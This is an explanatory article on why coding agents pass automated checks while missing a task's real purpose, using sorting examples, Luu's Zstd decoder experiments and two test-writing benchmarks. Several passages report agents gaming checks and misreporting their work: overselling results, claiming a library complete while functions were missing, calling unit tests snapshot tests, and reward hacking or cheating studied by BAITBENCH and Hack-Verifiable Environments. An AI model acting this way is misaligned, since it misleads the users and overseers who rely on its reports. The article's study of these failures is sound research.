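# Why coding agents complete the checkable steps of a task and miss its purpose

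## What does it mean to complete the checkable steps and miss the purpose?

A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that reads files, writes code and runs commands in a loop until it declares a task finished. Willison, in *Agentic manual testing*, says the defining feature of a coding agent is that it can execute the code it writes, so it can test a program, read the errors and try again. A developer types a request in ordinary language and gets back a changed program and a message that the work is complete. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents requests drawn from 140 open-source projects and found that agents report a request as done once their own tests pass, even when those tests miss a mistake.

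In September 2026, a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, responded to an article about what agents do when a user names a testing technique. The commenter made the broader claim that agents often satisfy the most obvious and easily verified part of a task and lose track of "the constraint that actually determines success". For example, an agent asked to use fuzzing generates random bytes, and one asked to use formal verification proves a property that is of little use to anyone. The commenter tentatively suggested that agents may know the techniques well enough but have too weak a grasp of the goal. Other participants disputed this.

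The comment therefore describes what agents do and proposes an explanation, but evidence for the description does not necessarily support the explanation. Related complaints appeared earlier. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described AI systems that oversell their work, stop early and claim to have finished, mostly on large tasks and tasks that a program cannot easily check. The Hacker News claim goes further because it covers tasks where a check exists and the agent passes it.

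### One sorting function, five ways to check it

Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the agent writes one that always returns an empty list. The output is in order, since an empty list has no element larger than the next one, but it is useless. Sorting also requires the output to contain exactly the elements of the input, each the same number of times, though people rarely state this. This is the decisive constraint of the task, meaning the requirement whose violation makes the result useless even if the agent carried out every visible step.

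Current agents are unlikely to deliver anything so crude. A more believable version of the same fault is a sorting function that passes the numbers through a set, which keeps only one copy of each value. The function correctly turns `[3, 1, 2]` into `[1, 2, 3]`, but it turns `[3, 1, 3]` into `[1, 3]` instead of `[1, 3, 3]`.

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The test "sorting `[3, 1, 2]` gives `[1, 2, 3]`" catches the function that always returns an empty list. It misses the function that loses duplicates, and a hundred more examples would miss it too if none of them repeated a number. Tests that check only that the result is a list, that it is in order, or that sorting an empty list gives an empty list miss even the always-empty function. Programmers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the program that the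 tests execute. A single call executes every line of the always-empty function, so any test that calls it reaches 100 percent coverage. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on independent checks for agent-written software, calls coverage a weak proxy for finding faults. It cites Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found no strong correlation between coverage and fault-finding once they controlled for the number of tests.

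*High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs* (2025) describes fuzzing as running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes or other anomalies. The always-empty function never crashes, so an agent can run it on a million random lists and truthfully report no crashes.

Fuzzing can also fail earlier, at the input. Suppose the sorting function sits behind a parser that reads lists from a text file. Random bytes almost never form a valid list, so the parser rejects them and the sorting code does not run. *SDLLMFuzz* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of random and mutated inputs, which programs often reject during early parsing, before running their deeper logic. The usual remedy is structured input, which is valid enough to pass the first checks and reach the code where faults lie. One way to produce it is to generate inputs from a grammar of the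 file format. Better inputs would exercise the sorting code, but a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would still not detect a missing element.

In property-based testing, the programmer states a rule that must hold for all inputs, and a library tests it on generated ones. Sorting is a popular classroom example. F# for Fun and Profit's programming tutorial *Choosing properties in practice, part 1* proposes a series of rules for sorting and looks for a wrong function that obeys each one. A function that returns an empty list passes 100 generated tests of the rule "each element is no larger than the next". Requiring the output to be as long as the input excludes that function, but not one that repeats the first element, so that `[1, 2, 3]` becomes `[1, 1, 1]`. Utrecht University's lecture slides use a similar function, `evilNoSort`, which returns a list of ones. Such functions are excluded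 only by the rule that the output must be a permutation of the input, that is, the same elements rearranged. Order and permutation together are enough to specify sorting.

Two details of the tutorial suggest why someone might stop too soon. One candidate rule is that adding one to every element and then sorting gives the same list as sorting and then adding one. This looks like a thoughtful mathematical property, but a function that returns its input unsorted also satisfies it. The second detail is that the permutation rule takes by far the most work to check. The tutorial first compares the output with every possible rearrangement of the input. A list of ten elements has 3,628,800 of these, so the test run hangs. The check then requires a separate comparison function, while the order rule took two lines.

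Mutation testing examines the tests themselves. A tool makes small deliberate changes to the program, for instance replacing `x == y` with `x != y`, and runs the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

mutation score = killed mutants ÷ non-equivalent mutants

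An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test could detect it, and the formula leaves it out. The mutation score is a stronger criterion than coverage, and *Who Verifies the Builder?* cites evidence that tests which detect mutants also tend to detect real faults. But the score depends on which mutants someone made. Suppose a sorting function is correct, but its tests check only that the output is in order. If the agent makes five mutants by hand, each with a reversed comparison that scrambles the output, the tests kill all five and score 100 percent. A mutant that drops the last element would have survived and shown that the tests don't check for missing elements, but the agent did not make one. Mutation testing also compares mutants with the existing program, even if that program is wrong. If the program always returns an empty list and a test requires that sorting `[3,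 1, 2]` gives `[]`, the test passes and kills every mutant that returns anything else for that input.

Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that a program, or a model of it, has a stated property. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) states what a proof about sorting has to establish in Rocq, a language and tool for writing and checking proofs. For a sorting function *f* and every list *l*:

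permutation(*f*(*l*), *l*) ∧ IsSorted(*f*(*l*))

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the proof has two parts. An agent can prove the right-hand part alone for the always-empty function in about one line, because an empty list is sorted by definition. Rocq correctly accepts this proof, but the agent chose the wrong theorem to prove. An even weaker theorem, "if the output is in order, then the output is in order", holds for every function. A proof of such a statement is called a vacuous proof, which is valid but cannot rule out any wrong program. Proving order alone is not vacuous, because it excludes functions that leave the list out of order.

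### Oracles, proxies and specifications

In each of these examples an automated check passed, and what it reported was true. An oracle is whatever is used to decide whether an output is right, such as the expected value in a unit test, the crash detector in a fuzzer, a stated property, or a person looking at the screen. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the test oracle problem as the difficulty of telling correct from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input, and treats it as a bottleneck for automated testing. In *Sortacle*, a programming assignment at Brown University, students write an oracle for functions that sort people by age. Two people of the same age may appear in either order, so comparing the output with a fixed answer can reject a correct function. The students' oracle must instead check the relation between input and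 output, and they test it on sorting functions that they have broken on purpose.

A proxy is something easy to check that stands in for what the user wants, as "the tests pass" stands in for "the program is correct". Proxies are unavoidable because nobody can run a program on every possible input. They become a problem when a result can satisfy the proxy but violate the decisive constraint, which also happens in practice. In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, the computer scientist Regehr (2026) describes a C compiler written by Anthropic's Claude that passed a demanding public test suite but still had 34 bugs "within easy reach" that made it translate programs wrongly. Regehr also had Codex write transfer functions, which are compiler routines that work out what is certain about the result of an operation. These routines must be sound, meaning they never report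 anything false, and precise, meaning they report as much as they can. An empty routine is sound and fast, but it is useless because it reports nothing, much like the empty list.

A user's request is a specification, a statement of what a program must do, but it is usually incomplete. "Sort this list" omits the most important constraint because everyone takes it for granted. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a user who has an intent *I* and writes a prompt *P* that carries only part of *I*. The agent works from *P*, which leaves out the constraints the user assumed and the alternatives the user silently rejected. The paper counts any case where an agent satisfies *P* to the letter but violates *I* as reward hacking, the usual term for scoring well on a measure while defeating its aim. That is too broad for the present question because it groups an agent that exploits a known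 loophole with one that had no way of knowing what the user meant.

### Four cases that look alike from outside

A user who receives the function that always returns an empty list and the message "all tests pass" cannot tell from those alone what went wrong. The agent may have pursued the proxy in good faith, treating ordered output as all that sorting requires, with no sign in its reasoning that it saw a difference between the check and the goal. It may have gamed the check knowingly, noting in its reasoning that elements were missing and going ahead because the tests don't check for them. It may have been unable to write a working function, which is implausible for sorting but not for a compression format. Or the task may have been unclear, for example if the user asked only for "a function that returns an ordered list". The Hacker News claim is mainly about agents acting in good faith.

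In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two agents a task with almost no ambiguity, so the results help show whether an unclear task is to blame when agents miss the purpose. The agents had to rebuild a data table, a component of web pages, in a different programming framework and deliver it as a reusable library. The running original served as the specification, so its behaviour left nothing to interpret, and the written instructions demanded reusable parts and ruled out a monolithic demo. In twelve runs, the agents could run 222 tests but not read them. In seven of those runs, at least one of four central functions worked only because the agent had written it into a demo page, while the library's own version was unused or missing. All seven runs still passed at least 221 tests. An unclear request is a poor explanation for these failures, though two agents and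 one task cannot establish how common they are.

Inability needs a different test, which is to tell the agent that its result is wrong, without saying how, and see whether it can repair it. Cuadron and Gupta did this after requests where the agent's program had failed hidden tests, which the agent never sees. Given only that message and one round of repair, agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their misses, depending on the model. When the message named the failing test, they fixed between a quarter and a half. So agents had failed to notice at least some of their original errors, but the repairs don't cleanly separate failure to notice from inability, because a second attempt may also succeed by luck. In the same benchmark, agents completed 51 percent of the 20-request chains on an average attempt, but at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 71 percent. An unrepaired miss doesn't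 prove inability either, since the bare message gives no hint of where to look. A better test would state the decisive constraint outright ("keep every element, including duplicates") and let the agent try several times. If it still failed, inability would be the likelier explanation.

Good faith and knowing gaming are the hardest pair to tell apart, and the evidence has to come largely from the agent's recorded reasoning. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had a language model judge the runs in which agents took them. Six of seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in 88 to 100 percent of those runs, while the seventh, Kimi K2.5, showed no awareness in 47 percent of its own. But an agent can be aware of a shortcut without recognizing that it is illegitimate. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9 percent of its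 runs and questioned its validity in 1.1 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7 percent. An agent that notices an effective route and never doubts it is closer to good faith than a reader would infer from the awareness rates alone.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a study of agents that cheat at games, relies on two signs of intent. The first is reasoning in which a model acknowledges the rules and dismisses the legitimate options before cheating. This is strong evidence when it occurs. The second is repetition, since a model that has cheated once almost always cheats again. Repetition makes an accident unlikely, but a sincere misunderstanding would also repeat. A better test might be to have the agent write down what would make the result useless before it sees any check. If it lists "missing elements" and then delivers the always-empty function, it knew about the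 constraint, though it may have lost track of it while working.

Even a full record of a run can leave unclear whether the agent knew it had missed the purpose. In one of the runs that Ma and colleagues examined, the agent resolved to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which reads like a decision to satisfy only the check. Its closing message then declared the component library complete, although three of the four functions had no implementation in the library. The agent may have knowingly misreported its work, or it may never have noticed the gap.

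## What did agents do when told to use a named technique?

In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (September 2026), the programmer Dan Luu looked at how well an agent tests its work when its user has no expertise in testing and has only heard that a certain technique is good. Such a user might add "Use QuickCheck" or "Use Lean 4" to a request and leave the rest to the agent. The article, which set off the Hacker News discussion, describes several thousand agent runs.

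The agent had to write a complete Zstd decoder in the programming language Rust. Zstd is a widely used format for compressed data, and a decoder turns that data back into the original. Luu had already used this task to compare programming languages, and describes it more fully in that comparison. The agent received the RFC, the public document that specifies the format, along with its published corrections. It had no internet access, because models often cheat when they have it, and it never saw the tests that decided its score. The language comparison used 34 such tests, meant to cover cases that follow fairly easily from the RFC. Luu dropped another test because the RFC is ambiguous about the case it covered and the official Zstd program fails it too.

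The RFC defines what a decoder must do, and the decisive requirement is that it restore valid files exactly, so an unclear request explains little here.

The agent was Codex running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at two effort settings, "medium" and the more expensive "xhigh". Luu ran each condition 80 times at each setting and recorded the share of runs that passed every hidden test, so a decoder that failed a single test counted as a failure. There were 26 prompt conditions:

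| Kind of instruction | Conditions |
|---|---|
| No technique named | Default (nothing added), "Make no mistakes", Adaptive (use whatever technique suits) |
| Tests on chosen inputs | Rust's built-in test framework, rstest, Insta, test-driven development |
| Generated or related inputs | Fuzzing, property-based testing, QuickCheck, Proptest, Hegel, metamorphic testing |
| Comparing or altering programs | Differential testing, mutation testing |
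| Reviewing the code | Audit, "Audit and fuzz risky areas" |
| Formal methods | Verus, Creusot, Kani, Lean 4, ACL2, Alloy, Spin, TLA+, SMT solvers |

Luu also tested four skills, which brought the total to thirty conditions and about 4,800 runs.

### The scores

Luu's follow-up, *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, reports that agents produced a fully correct decoder on average in about 63 percent of runs at medium effort and 77 percent at xhigh. The average cost per run was $3.50 at medium and $5.50 at xhigh.

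No condition scored far above the rest. Default, which had no instruction about testing, came ninth of thirty in Luu's ranking. "Make no mistakes", which Luu included as a joke, scored slightly higher, but its runs looked just like Default runs. It was in effect an accidental second control group, and its score suggests that small differences in the ranking are meaningless.

Luu thinks Default did well because most of the other instructions led agents to do useless work. Before looking at the results, Luu predicted with 52 percent confidence that formal methods would not come out ahead, reasoning that good testing and good proofs should do about equally well on a simple problem. The prediction was correct, but the experiment didn't test the reasoning, because agents used the formal tools so poorly.

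### What agents did under each instruction

Agents told to use fuzzing mostly sent random bytes to their decoder, which rejected them as invalid. They also made random changes to valid files, and the decoder mostly rejected those too. Agents generated structured inputs in only 10 of 160 runs, and in about half of those they found real bugs, some of them non-trivial. This is some of the best evidence in the experiment that a technique helps when an agent applies it properly, though the sample is small and those agents may have been doing better work in other respects.

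Agents told to "Audit and fuzz risky areas" fuzzed more relevant parts of the decoder, but they still often generated invalid inputs, and many looked only for crashes. A decoder that returns the wrong file without crashing passes that check, as does the sorting function that always returns an empty list.

Results were little better with the property-based testing libraries. Every agent told to use QuickCheck did, but 63 of the 160 runs checked only one property. Most of the tests were simple smoke tests, which check little more than whether the program runs, and the inputs were often fully random. Agents using Hegel, a newer library, typically wrote the decoder and ran ordinary tests before reading Hegel's documentation and adding one to four simple properties.

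Proptest did somewhat better. When a generated input makes a test fail, Proptest looks for a simpler input that also fails, a process called shrinking, and this sometimes helped agents with real bugs. Agents told only to use "property-based testing" could choose any library, and all of them chose Proptest, so two groups did nearly the same thing. Both scored well above average, which is slightly stronger evidence than one high score, though Luu still found most of the tests poor.

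Metamorphic testing checks that related inputs give suitably related outputs. Agents came up with some rules that were true and worth checking. For example, inserting a skippable frame (data that decoders ignore) must not change the output. But these rules did not cover the parts of the decoder that agents tended to get wrong.

Verus, one of the formal methods, is built to prove that Rust code matches a specification. Agents used it to prove abstract facts about Zstd rather than to check the decoder's code. For example, they proved that an operation stays in bounds if its starting position is valid. The bugs were seldom in what these proofs covered. Many proofs were vacuous. In one, the agent assumed that three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* were each positive and no larger than a limit called the window, then concluded the same of *c*, *a* and *b*. Agents using the theorem prover Lean 4 also mostly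 proved arithmetic facts away from the risky code.

TLA+ is a language for describing how a system moves from state to state, with tools that check the description for errors. Of 160 agents told to use it, 159 built a model of some kind. Thirty of those models covered entropy coding, the part of Zstd that gives common symbols shorter codes, where agents often made mistakes. Agents sometimes found and fixed errors in their models, but Luu found no case where a model led to a change in the Rust code. Agents built the models after much of the decoder and many ordinary tests existed, and runs with more elaborate models were no more correct. With Spin, another model checker, modelling a behaviour did not correlate with passing the hidden tests for it.

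One agent changed its code after Alloy, a tool that searches a model for counterexamples, found one that depended on an 8-bit number overflowing. The decoder used 64-bit numbers, which could not overflow on those inputs, so the change added complexity to prevent an impossible bug. Kani, which checks Rust code directly, caught one non-trivial bug in the decoder, in one run of 160.

Agents in nearly all conditions relied on ordinary unit tests to find bugs. Telling them to use Rust's built-in test framework didn't make their code more correct either, although they wrote twice as many tests as usual at medium effort and a quarter more at xhigh. The extra tests mostly missed the risky behaviour or recorded a wrong answer as the expected one.

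In test-driven development, or TDD, a programmer writes a failing test, then just enough code to make it pass, and repeats. Agents told to use TDD had a failing test before any substantial code in 67 of 160 runs, compared with none of the 160 Default runs, and they wrote about twice as many tests, but few followed TDD's fine-grained cycle. They scored below average and were more likely than other agents to test only the easy cases of a feature. Yossi Kreinin, a programmer who commented on Luu's draft, suggested that someone who writes tests before the code knows less about which cases will be hard. Birgitta Böckeler's smaller, exploratory trial in August 2026, *TDD inside the agent loop*, found no clear difference in quality when an agent followed TDD. Anthropic's model Opus judged quality in that trial, whereas Luu used hidden tests.

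Differential testing runs the same input through two or more implementations and looks for disagreements. In 135 of 160 runs, agents did something loosely like this, but none built two full implementations. Where a comparison could have caught a bug, they generally wrote the same logic twice and put the same mistake in both copies. Comparing two versions can't reveal a mistake they share, and it is hard to avoid shared mistakes when one agent writes both versions after reading the RFC once. The differential testing condition had the third-lowest score.

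The audits had a similar weakness. Of 160 agents told to audit their code after writing it, 152 did so, and 151 reported an issue and changed something. They generally chose reasonable places to look, but often repeated the original mistake in the audit. The 42 runs in which the agent handed the review to a separate agent scored worse, perhaps because agents sought help when the work was already going badly. Audit had the best score of any technique at xhigh but scored below average at medium.

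In other conditions agents hardly used the technique. The library rstest is meant to let tests share prepared data, but agents wrote ordinary unit tests in it without using that feature. Agents told to do mutation testing usually made a few changes to the code by hand and otherwise tested as they normally would. Agents barely used Insta, a library for snapshot testing, which compares output with a saved correct copy. The programmer Jamie Brandon told Luu that on one project, agents asked for snapshot tests wrote unit tests and reported them as snapshot tests.

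The Hacker News claim fits some of these cases better than others. An agent that builds a TLA+ model without affecting the program, or runs QuickCheck on one trivial property, has carried out the visible step and missed its purpose. An agent that ignores rstest's features has done no more of the visible step than import the library. At medium effort, agents mostly skipped the instruction to audit and fuzz risky areas. The last two cases are ordinary failures to follow an instruction, and can be explained without supposing that agents lose sight of a goal.

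### Two bugs that the tests missed

Zstd stores some of its data as a stream of bits that the decoder must read backward, from the last bit written to the first. Agents often got the direction wrong, and some wrote a test for it that passed anyway.

In one medium-effort run that Luu examined, the agent named bit order as a risk, worked out the answer independently and audited its code. It still delivered a decoder that read the stream backwards, because its test input was a palindrome. If the correct order of eight bits is `11010010`, a decoder that reads from the wrong end gets `01001011`, and comparing the two exposes the error. But `10011001` is the same in both directions, so a test that uses it can't detect the error.

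A random input would probably have worked better here. One in sixteen random 8-bit sequences is a palindrome, and for 64 bits the chance is about one in four billion. When people and models make up a small example by hand, they tend to choose a tidy one, and tidy examples are often symmetrical.

Agents made the same kind of mistake with Zstd's jump table, which tells the decoder where each of four separately compressed streams begins. If all four streams in a test are identical, the test cannot detect that the decoder has put them in the wrong order. Agents using Verus wrote a test for the jump table in 89 of 160 runs, the same number as agents in the Default condition, but their tests more often had identical streams or wrong expected answers.

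The other bug is a single wrong operator. At one point the decoder has to combine two bytes into a number:

*n* = byte1 + 256 × byte2 + 32512

Many agents wrote a bitwise OR instead of the last plus sign. A bitwise OR takes two numbers in binary and gives a 1 wherever either has a 1. It equals addition only when the numbers have no 1 in the same position, because addition carries a digit when they do and OR does not. Programmers often join bytes with OR, which is safe for byte1 and 256 × byte2 because they never have a 1 in the same position. But 32512 is `0111111100000000` in binary, so it shares a 1 with almost every non-zero value of 256 × byte2.

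| byte1 | byte2 | With plus (correct) | With OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32,512 | 32,512 |
| 200 | 0 | 32,712 | 32,712 |
| 0 | 1 | 32,768 | 32,512 |
| 10 | 40 | 42,762 | 32,522 |
| 0 | 128 | 65,280 | 65,280 |

The two versions agree only when byte2 is 0 or 128. An agent that tries the formula with byte2 set to 0, the simplest choice, will get the right answer every time.

Of the 65,536 possible pairs of bytes, 65,024 expose the error, so one random pair given directly to this code would catch it more than 99 percent of the time. Random whole files almost never reach the code, because a compressed Zstd frame must begin with four fixed bytes, which a random file matches about once in 4.3 billion attempts. At a million files per second, a fuzzer would take over an hour on average to produce one file that passes this first check, and the headers that follow would probably be invalid.

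Starting from valid files is of limited help, because ordinary files seldom contain a block that would expose the wrong operator. The formula gives the number of sequences in a block, where a sequence is an instruction to copy some new bytes and then repeat a stretch of earlier output. Zstd uses this formula only for counts of 32,512 or more, and shorter encodings for smaller counts. A block can hold at most 131,072 bytes of output, so the wrong operator matters only in blocks whose sequences produce four bytes or fewer on average. A tester has to build such a block on purpose or test the formula separately.

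Even then, the test needs a reliable source of expected answers. If the agent computes them with the same OR, all 65,536 pairs pass. The test can avoid this by checking that raising byte2 by one raises the result by 256. The OR version fails that check as soon as byte2 goes from 0 to 1.

An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, could also have found the error. The agent could have used it to search for two bytes for which the RFC's formula and the code's formula give different results. Agents in the SMT condition proved properties related to this computation, then still wrote the wrong operator in Rust. A proof about the formula in the solver doesn't show that the Rust line is correct unless the agent also checks that the two match.

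### How much weight the experiment can bear

The ranking of conditions is weak evidence. For two conditions with 80 runs each and true pass rates near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between them is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 80) ≈ 0.155

or about 15 percentage points. It is still about 13 points near the xhigh average of 77 percent. Comparing thirty conditions at once makes chance differences more likely. If every condition had the same true pass rate of 63 percent, the best and worst of the thirty would still differ by about 22 points on average. Luu's results chart fits all thirty conditions, at both effort levels, on an axis from 55 to 85 percent, which leaves little room for differences larger than chance would produce. Luu also warns against drying strong conclusions from the order.

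The finding that agents did better with no instruction than with most instructions also calls for caution. Default's average over both effort levels comes from 160 runs, and chance alone could move it by about 7 points in either direction. It is much safer to conclude that naming a technique brought no clear benefit than that it did harm, though Luu's explanation for why it might do harm is plausible.

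The counts of what agents did are more reliable. If 10 of 160 fuzzing runs used structured inputs, the true rate for this model and prompt is probably between 3 and 11 percent, so structured fuzzing was rare even at the top of that range. But these counts depend on judgement. Luu does not explain how each run was classified, and says that asking language models to analyse the results produced poor reasoning. Luu also has no experience with tools like Verus and describes Alloy as far outside their own expertise. Luu could see that a proof repeats its assumptions without much expertise, but would need more to judge which model of Zstd would have been worth building.

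Most of the evidence comes from one task, and a few traps in that task can decide a condition's score. Luu reports that in the language comparison, 36 of 40 medium-effort Clojure programs failed tests because of a single mistake in converting bytes. A format with different traps might change how the testing techniques rank. Luu also ran each condition 40 times on IMAP, the protocol that mail programs use to read messages on a server, and saw similarly poor use of the techniques. This suggests that the agents' behaviour isn't specific to Zstd, but the IMAP runs add little evidence about correctness because the task was too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol.

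Outsiders cannot yet repeat the experiment exactly, because Luu has quoted only some of the added instructions and postponed writing up the experimental details. Coding agents built the original Zstd evaluation. Luu counted more than 100 faults fixed in it across the different languages and expected more to remain. A setup error caused a couple of striking early results in the testing experiment. ACL2, a theorem prover that scored above Default, often ran out of memory, and Luu excluded those runs, which could have biased its score in either direction.

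The prompts were deliberately short, to show what an inexperienced user gets from naming a technique, so the results don't show what an agent can do when someone explains which inputs or properties matter. In Luu's experience, a few more sentences after seeing the first attempt often help a great deal. The experiment also didn't have an expert use each tool on the same decoder, so nobody can say how many of the failed runs would have succeeded with good fuzzing or a well-chosen proof.

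### Newer models

Some of these findings already look dated. When Luu repeated the Zstd task with GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, agents passed all hidden tests in over 99 percent of runs at medium effort, for about $1 each. Agents told to use fuzzing now generated structured inputs that reached the relevant code and found non-trivial bugs. Fuzzing with random bytes was therefore specific to a particular model and prompt, and was largely gone in the newer model. But the better fuzzing could not measurably raise scores, because they were already close to perfect in nearly every condition.

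IMAP was still hard enough to separate the conditions. Default again did fairly well, and some techniques did somewhat better at a higher cost.

Luu next tested a much larger task, reimplementing Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. The agents could see one set of tests, and Luu scored them on another. Each condition had only 25 runs of about 14 turns each, and all the runs together cost about $90,000 at list prices. No condition reached full correctness, but many techniques beat Default this time, though TDD again did poorly. When libraries forced agents to use property-based testing, they finally wrote the kind of tests the technique is meant to produce. Differential testing led agents to examine tests and invariants more closely.

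The techniques that beat Default were all compared with the same 25 Default runs, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems. If those runs were unlucky, many techniques would look good at once, as Luu acknowledges. The results also only partly support the idea that writing many small tests makes agents tailor their code to the tests they can see. TDD fit that pattern, with hidden-test scores that were low relative to its visible-test scores. Rust's built-in test framework did not, although one would expect it to encourage the same habit.

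## How good are the tests that agents write from a specification?

Luu judged the agents' tests by reading them and by whether the finished decoder worked. A more direct measure is to run an agent's tests on deliberately broken programs and count how many they catch. Two benchmarks from October 2026 did this with tests that agents wrote from a specification.

### Valid tests that miss faults

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write a complete test suite for each of 165 open-source command-line programs, including the search tool ripgrep and the database SQLite. The agents worked from each program's specification and never saw the program itself. The median specification has about 5,600 words in 23 sections.

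Each program comes with a reference test suite, typically several hundred tests, and an average of 74 mutants. To make a mutant, a coding agent took one requirement and one reference test that checks it, then changed the program so that this test fails. The mutants were then reworked so that as few other tests as possible fail. Of the finished mutants, 73 percent fail only one reference test. For example, ast-grep, a code search tool, has a `run` command that must accept several files. One mutant ignores the second file and otherwise works normally.

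The benchmark reports each suite's validity (the share of its tests that pass on the correct program) and its mutation score (the share of mutants it catches). Only valid tests count toward the mutation score, because a test that always fails would catch every mutant. The reference suite catches every mutant, so a perfect score is possible. The agents also wrote programs from the same specifications, and the last column shows how many reference tests those programs passed.

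| Model | Validity | Mutation score | Cost per test suite | Reference tests passed by its program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | $10.56 | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | $2.18 | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | $1.63 | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | $0.89 | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | $0.14 | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | $0.03 | 65.4% |

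For an application with 74 mutants, a score of 55.5 percent means Opus 5's tests catch about 41 and miss about 33. Each missed mutant is a program that breaks a stated requirement but passes every valid test. GPT-6 Astra's tests would miss about 37.

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. Misunderstanding the specification is indeed a poor explanation for most of the misses, since an agent that had misread it could hardly write a program that passes 92 percent of the reference tests (last column). But the two percentages are not directly comparable. A loop over file names handles a second file even if the programmer never thinks about that case, whereas a tester has to decide to try two files. The mutants are also unusually narrow. A fault that broke many behaviours at once would be easier to catch, so 55.5 percent is not an estimate of the share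 of ordinary bugs the tests would find.

### More tests, longer specifications and a program to consult

The instructions clearly stated that mutation testing would decide the score and that the suite "must kill any mutants that go against the spec". They also called for at least one meaningful test of each documented behaviour. An agent can do this with one simple test per behaviour and still miss the input that exposes a fault.

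The tests are weak partly because agents stop early. Agents had six hours per application, but Opus 5 finished after 37 minutes on average and GPT-5.6 Sol after eight minutes. Opus wrote about 9 percent fewer tests than the reference suites contain, and Sol about 80 percent fewer. Raising Sol's reasoning effort from low to xhigh increased its mutation score from 31.3 to 46.5 percent and its cost from $0.45 to $2.40 per application.

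Agents tended to score lower on longer specifications. The correlation between the number of sections and the mutation score was −0.42 for Sol and −0.16 for Opus. The growth of Opus's test suites more closely matched that of the reference suites.

Giving Sol the correct program to run barely improved its mutation score, which went from 37.7 to 38.1 percent. Its validity rose from 94.4 to 98.4 percent because it could look up the right answers, but running the program doesn't help a tester who never thinks of the case to test, such as passing two files. The quality of the specification mattered much more. On 30 applications with extensive developer documentation, Sol scored 25.5 percent with the benchmark's specification and 4.0 percent with the developers' own documents, which are closer to what most users would supply.

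Some agents built their own aids without being asked. Egashira and colleagues searched the records of the runs and found that Opus had tried to write a trial version of the program for 149 of the 165 applications and to make mutants for 33. Gemini tried mutants for 12, DeepSeek for four and Sol for none. Opus had the best score, but Sol scored higher than DeepSeek without making any mutants. Opus also wrote far more tests than Sol, so comparing the models can't show what the mutants contributed. Even Opus tried mutants for only one application in five, although it had read that mutation testing would decide its score.

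Most of the misses are mundane. Sol tested ast-grep with only one file, so it missed a mutant that ignores the second file, which Opus caught by testing with two. Another specification required a completion script for Elvish, a command-line shell, and the mutant produced one for a different shell, Zsh. Opus requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so the Zsh script passed. Together, the suites from Opus, Sol and Gemini caught 59 percent of all mutants, against 54 percent for Opus alone, so Sol and Gemini also missed most of the mutants that Opus missed.

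### Checks that copy the program

The 291 tasks in *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) are narrower, each covering a single requirement from a real Python project. The agent sees the project's code, including a reference implementation of the feature, but isn't told whether that implementation is correct. It is told to treat the requirement as the standard. It then writes a set of inputs and a separate check that must give the right verdict on any permitted input.

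In one task from astropy, an astronomy library, a function that validates a setting must raise a `TypeError` unless it receives `None`, a string or a `Cosmology` object. The faulty version also accepts numbers, and the original tests miss this error. The benchmark runs the agent's check on the faulty version, on the correct one, and on alternative versions that differ elsewhere but satisfy the requirement.

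Detection is the share of tasks in which the check rejects the faulty version. The false alarm rate is the share in which it rejects the correct version or a permitted alternative. A check is faithful if it detects the fault and raises no false alarm. Codex wrote a faithful check for the astropy task. The check determines from the input whether the requirement calls for a `TypeError`, and it asserts nothing about any other input. If the check had also required the exact wording of the reference's error message, it would have rejected a correct program with a differently worded message.

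| Agent | Detection | False alarms | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

No agent succeeded on more than 63 percent of tasks, because each missed some faults and wrongly rejected some valid programs. Sol's checks missed the fault in 18 percent of tasks, and in another 20 percent they caught it but also rejected a program that met the requirement. GLM-5.3 missed more faults but wrongly rejected fewer programs, so the two scored about the same. A benchmark that counted only detected faults would have put Sol clearly ahead.

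Mislabelled tasks are unlikely to explain these results. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 tasks by hand and confirmed the labels for 98 percent. The scores also err in the agents' favour, because a check can be too strict in a way that none of the benchmark's few alternative versions reveals.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents based their checks on the requirement or the code by repeating 100 tasks with the faulty version as the reference. An agent working from the requirement should do about as well as before. Each cell below gives the result with the correct reference, then with the faulty one.

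| Agent | Detection | Correct version rejected | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% | 68% → 39% |
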